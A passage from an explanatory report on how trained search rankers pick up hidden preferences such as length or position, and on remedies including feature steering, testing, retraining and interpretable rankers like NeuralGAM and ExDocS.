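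Strengthening a feature for jobs and wages in a query about the purpose of university raised the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that such edits may not have the intended effect. Feature labels can also be misleading. One of the five strongest features for a passage about divorce lawyers' fees had a label that mentioned tennis, courts and Wimbledon. The labels come from the words that activate each feature, so they would probably be a poor way to find a preference for length or position.

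### Are trained preferences hidden?

Kim's worry about machine learning seems right for preferences that nobody has identified, because no test covers them. A correction can also have unintended effects, as removing hard negatives did. Even if a ranker passes a check, the next version may not, since MacAvaney and colleagues found that BERT rankers trained identically from different random starting points sometimes responded to the same edit in opposite ways.

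The case for testing and retraining is much stronger for preferences that researchers have already identified. Yu and colleagues could even choose which position a model would favour. Google's click signal was only a ratio of two counts, but its flaws also had to be found and corrected. However, most of this evidence comes from embedding models, and this report has no results for any of the above remedies on the LLM rerankers now in use.

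Engineers could also build a ranker whose parts they can interpret. NeuralGAM, which Anand and colleagues describe in their survey, gives each input feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so an engineer could plot the effect of length as a curve, much as Google's engineers plot their signals. But it needs a list of numerical features, which neural rankers had let engineers do without. ExDocS, another system in the survey, reorders documents using interpretable features. Users found it easier to interpret than EXS, but its rankings were worse.
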